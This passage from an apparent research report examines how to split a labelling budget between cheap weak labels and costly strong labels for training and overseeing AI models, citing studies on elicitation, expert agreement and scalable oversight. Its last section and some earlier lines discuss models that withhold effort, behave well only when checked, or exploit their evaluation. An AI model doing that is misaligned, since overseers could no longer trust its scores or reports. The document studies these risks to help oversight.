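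Another of its results favours expensive labels. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated a smaller set of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. So 2,000 problems with carefully checked answers would do about as well as 50,000 that the student sees once. This works because the same correct answer can be used to mark every attempt at a problem. An engineer's verdict on a program can't be reused like this, since the student will write a different program next time.

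A few expensive labels also won't teach a student something it almost never does. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares sparse rewards, which a student typically earns only for complete success, with dense rewards, which give partial credit. On a mathematics task, a model that showed the target behaviour 26.6% of the time before training learned it from either type of reward. A version that started at 3.9% learned it only from dense rewards.

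The group method from the previous section suggests why. If a student succeeds 3.9% of the time, 73% of its groups of eight answers contain no success, and it learns nothing from those groups. At a 26.6% success rate, only 8% of groups contain no success. For a new skill, it may be better to spend the money on experts who give partial credit than on more reliable yes-or-no verdicts.

### When nobody can judge the hardest cases

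Suppose an AI system writes a program so large that no engineer can tell whether it is safe. The buyer can still get weak labels for it, but strong labels are available only for simpler programs, or for older ones whose flaws have since been discovered, for example because attackers broke in.

This works only if the student learns the right idea of the task on the easy cases and applies it to the hard ones. On simple programs, "unsafe" and "an engineer would call this unsafe" almost always give the same label, so the student could learn either one from the strong labels. On the large program, the two can give different labels because an engineer can miss unsafe code.

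The buyer's estimate of how reliable the weak labels are also has to hold for the harder examples, where it matters most. If a contractor is right about 95% of simple programs and 60% of complicated ones, strong labels on the simple programs will make the contractor look much more reliable than they are on the complicated ones. In the two-estimate model, the buyer would be measuring the systematic error b on one kind of example and using it for another.

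Waiting for the truth to emerge introduces its own bias, because attackers concentrate on programs worth attacking. A lack of known attacks therefore doesn't prove that a program is safe. Waiting is also too dangerous for some judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that most fields correct their mistakes by trying things and seeing what fails. But if developers wrongly conclude that a very powerful system is safe, they may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

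Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues disagree about how well training on easy examples transfers to hard ones, and some of the disagreement may come from the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small instances of step-by-step problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the larger instances, and GRPO did best. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. They also cite an earlier study in which models fine-tuned on easy problems didn't necessarily do better on hard ones, while reward models trained on easy problems could. Transfer in reward models would help here, because the buyer mainly needs a student that can judge hard answers, not write them.

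### Elicitation with no labels at all

Another approach is to do without outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model search for a set of labels that makes sense to it as a whole. Each set gets the score

α·(how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same problem that are both marked as correct. The search works as follows:

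1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, and let the model label it after reading the examples labelled so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions in the way that gives the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2, which can also revise earlier labels, then train the model on the result.

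The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after training. For Alpaca, a set of chatbot comparisons, the baseline is ordinary human labels, and the test answers are majority votes of four people.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
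| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

The blog task is the closest match to this section's problem, because people are bad at guessing a blogger's gender from a post, but the bloggers had stated it, so the correct answers are known. Five human annotators were right on 60% of the test posts and 53.8% of 48 training examples. If their errors were random, those 48 labels together would be worth a little over a quarter of one correct label.

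The researchers also applied the method to a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 comparisons, which they used to train a reward model and then an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were more accurate. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't establish that people would have preferred the same assistant.

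The method can't find a standard that the model has no basis for predicting. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. A few strong labels would probably have made that rule obvious. Even with a perfect search, somebody has to supply labels that specify which question the model should answer, and check that it is answering that question.

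*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods, including a version of this search that needs less compute, on data less favourable to them, and found that none was reliable. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions, every method was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

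Strong labels on easy examples did well in one of these tests. The researchers trained a probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.87. No method that learned from unlabelled commands exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of those commands were safe, as they usually would be in practice. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained the same way reached only 0.67, so we can't assume that such probes will transfer well.

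A buyer who has no strong labels for the task would not see these failures. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could seem to work until it fails badly, for instance while monitoring AI systems for crimes that people wouldn't notice. They didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, which might do better.

### How strong is a strong label?

Even experts disagree on some questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers judge 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

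| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Only judgements that researchers were very confident about after discussion clearly beat chance, and these made up 65 of 353 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. On the 50 where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten points.

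If there is a right answer and two researchers make independent errors at the same rate, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. By the earlier rule for random errors, a label from either researcher is worth 0.54 of a perfect one. At 53% agreement, the figure for ordinary judgements before discussion, it is worth only 0.06. These values are too high if the researchers share mistakes, because shared mistakes raise agreement without making either researcher more accurate.

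By the same reasoning, Fable 5 would be right about 64% of the time, and seven of its labels would be worth one filtered expert label. At almost any realistic price ratio, its labels would be the better buy. But its errors aren't random. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question shown with it, although their instructions warned against this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, though there were only 18 of these.

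The expert labels also took a lot of time to produce. For every 15 proposals, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes in discussion. With four researchers per proposal, the exercise took about 90 hours of expert time and produced 92 usable labels, or about an hour per label.

That hour gave each researcher only about ten minutes per proposal, and one reader of the online post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Another reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. One author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Nobody has tested whether several hours per proposal would bring agreement closer to 100%, or whether the remaining disagreement is about questions that more time can't settle.

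### Shared blind spots

All of this becomes harder if the evaluators miss the same things. Bowkis and colleagues discuss tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train a model for human approval on such tasks, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice. Further checks by similar models may add little. Suppose five checks each miss 20% of serious errors. All five would miss the same error 0.03% of the time if they failed independently, but 20% of the time if they failed for the same reason.

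Copies of one model are especially likely to fail together. *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* suggests that models could cross-check one another, but a reply points out that a systematic error in the training data will affect every copy.

A buyer can sometimes get a useful second opinion from a different model that is no more capable than the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests how well one model can detect another's errors. On the exam questions in MMLU, models of the same size from different families did best, and a stronger checker didn't clearly help. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger checker did help, presumably because it knew more answers. But Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of capable models are becoming more alike, so the benefit of using a different family may shrink.

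### Learning what evaluators believe

A student might learn to predict its evaluators' opinions instead of the truth. Bowkis and colleagues show how unreliable expert judgement can be with the example of the aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. A student trained on those physicists' labels would have learned to believe in the aether too, and would have scored very well when the same physicists checked its answers. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 provided a strong label, which another expert's opinion would not have done.

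The buyer can reduce this risk by using strong labels on cases where the truth is known to differ from what evaluators tend to believe. If hurried reviewers are right 95% of the time, only about five of 100 random strong labels will distinguish a student that has learned the truth from one that imitates reviewers. A collection of old programs that passed review and later turned out to be unsafe would distinguish them much better. But it would include only mistakes that somebody eventually discovered, so a student could pass the test and still repeat reviewers' undiscovered mistakes.

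### Using AI to make good judgements cheaper

The most hopeful reply to these objections is that AI systems can help people judge. An assistant could trace where untrusted input goes in a program and show the engineer the ten lines that matter. This help would make strong labels cheaper and shift the best split towards them. In the two-estimate model with a $100 budget, cutting the price of a strong label from $1 to 33 cents lowers the best weak share of spending from 22% to about 8%. Some judgements that were too slow to buy would also fit within the budget per action.

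Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes a way to test such help before superhuman systems exist. Researchers choose tasks that specialists can do but that ordinary people and current models can't do alone. They can then measure how close ordinary people with a model's help come to the specialists' answers, which serve as strong labels. The same design could measure how much expert time the help replaces, which a buyer needs to know to split the labelling budget.

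*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) looks for training procedures that use fewer human judgements. Its example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and gives a yes or no for each law the company may have broken. It also notes that AI assistance is difficult mainly because oversight matters most when the developer doesn't know whether any model can be trusted. If the assistant overlooks flaws that span two files, the engineer relying on it may miss them too, and the buyer will have paid for strong labels but received weak ones. Bowkis and colleagues add that even after splitting a hard judgement into easier parts, combining the answers is difficult because their errors may be related.

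### A lot of alignment data, or a little?

Researchers also disagree about how much human data it will take to get a very capable model to do what people intend. Some argue that it will take little, because a model that already understands the instruction "do what people intend" needs very little information to adopt it as its aim. Larger models also learn more from each example, and mistakes in the data may matter only in the last rounds of training.

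On the other hand, a yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information, and reinforcement learning from scratch has needed tens of millions of samples to master simple video games. As models take on more specialised work, people will need to specify more about how they want it done. Methods that need little human data also tend to let the model do much of the evaluation, and a model that understands its evaluation in detail may be better at exploiting it.

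The answer affects how a developer should organise the work. To collect a large amount of data, the developer must hire and train many people, check their work and guard against deliberate errors. With a few thousand examples, several experts could debate each one, and the developer could even consult the public.

*Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling* (2024) found that alignment scores level off as data grows, which suggests that developers may be using more data than they need. Similarly, 2,400 examples brought an early Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores. But an average score can level off while rare failures remain. If a kind of flaw appears in 1% of programs, a student that misses every instance can still score 99%.

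A mixture is possible here too. One proposal is for writers and others without technical training to debate a small core of examples, perhaps 0.01% of the total, and for models to produce the rest, about 10,000 for each core example. The core would be worth spending a lot on, because any systematic error in it could spread through the whole dataset.

### Models that withhold effort

The experiments in this report used students that showed no sign of resisting their training. A model that deliberately held back might respond differently to both kinds of label. A poor score could then reflect withheld effort rather than a need for more labels, and a good score on the cases that people check wouldn't guarantee the same effort on the others. Mallen and Belrose warn that their results may not carry over to such models, and Canavan and colleagues also exclude them.

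Strong labels on randomly chosen cases from ordinary use would still help, because they would make it harder for the model to behave well only when somebody was checking. These labels could reveal bad work but not whether the model was capable of better, which no split between weak and strong labels can show by itself.
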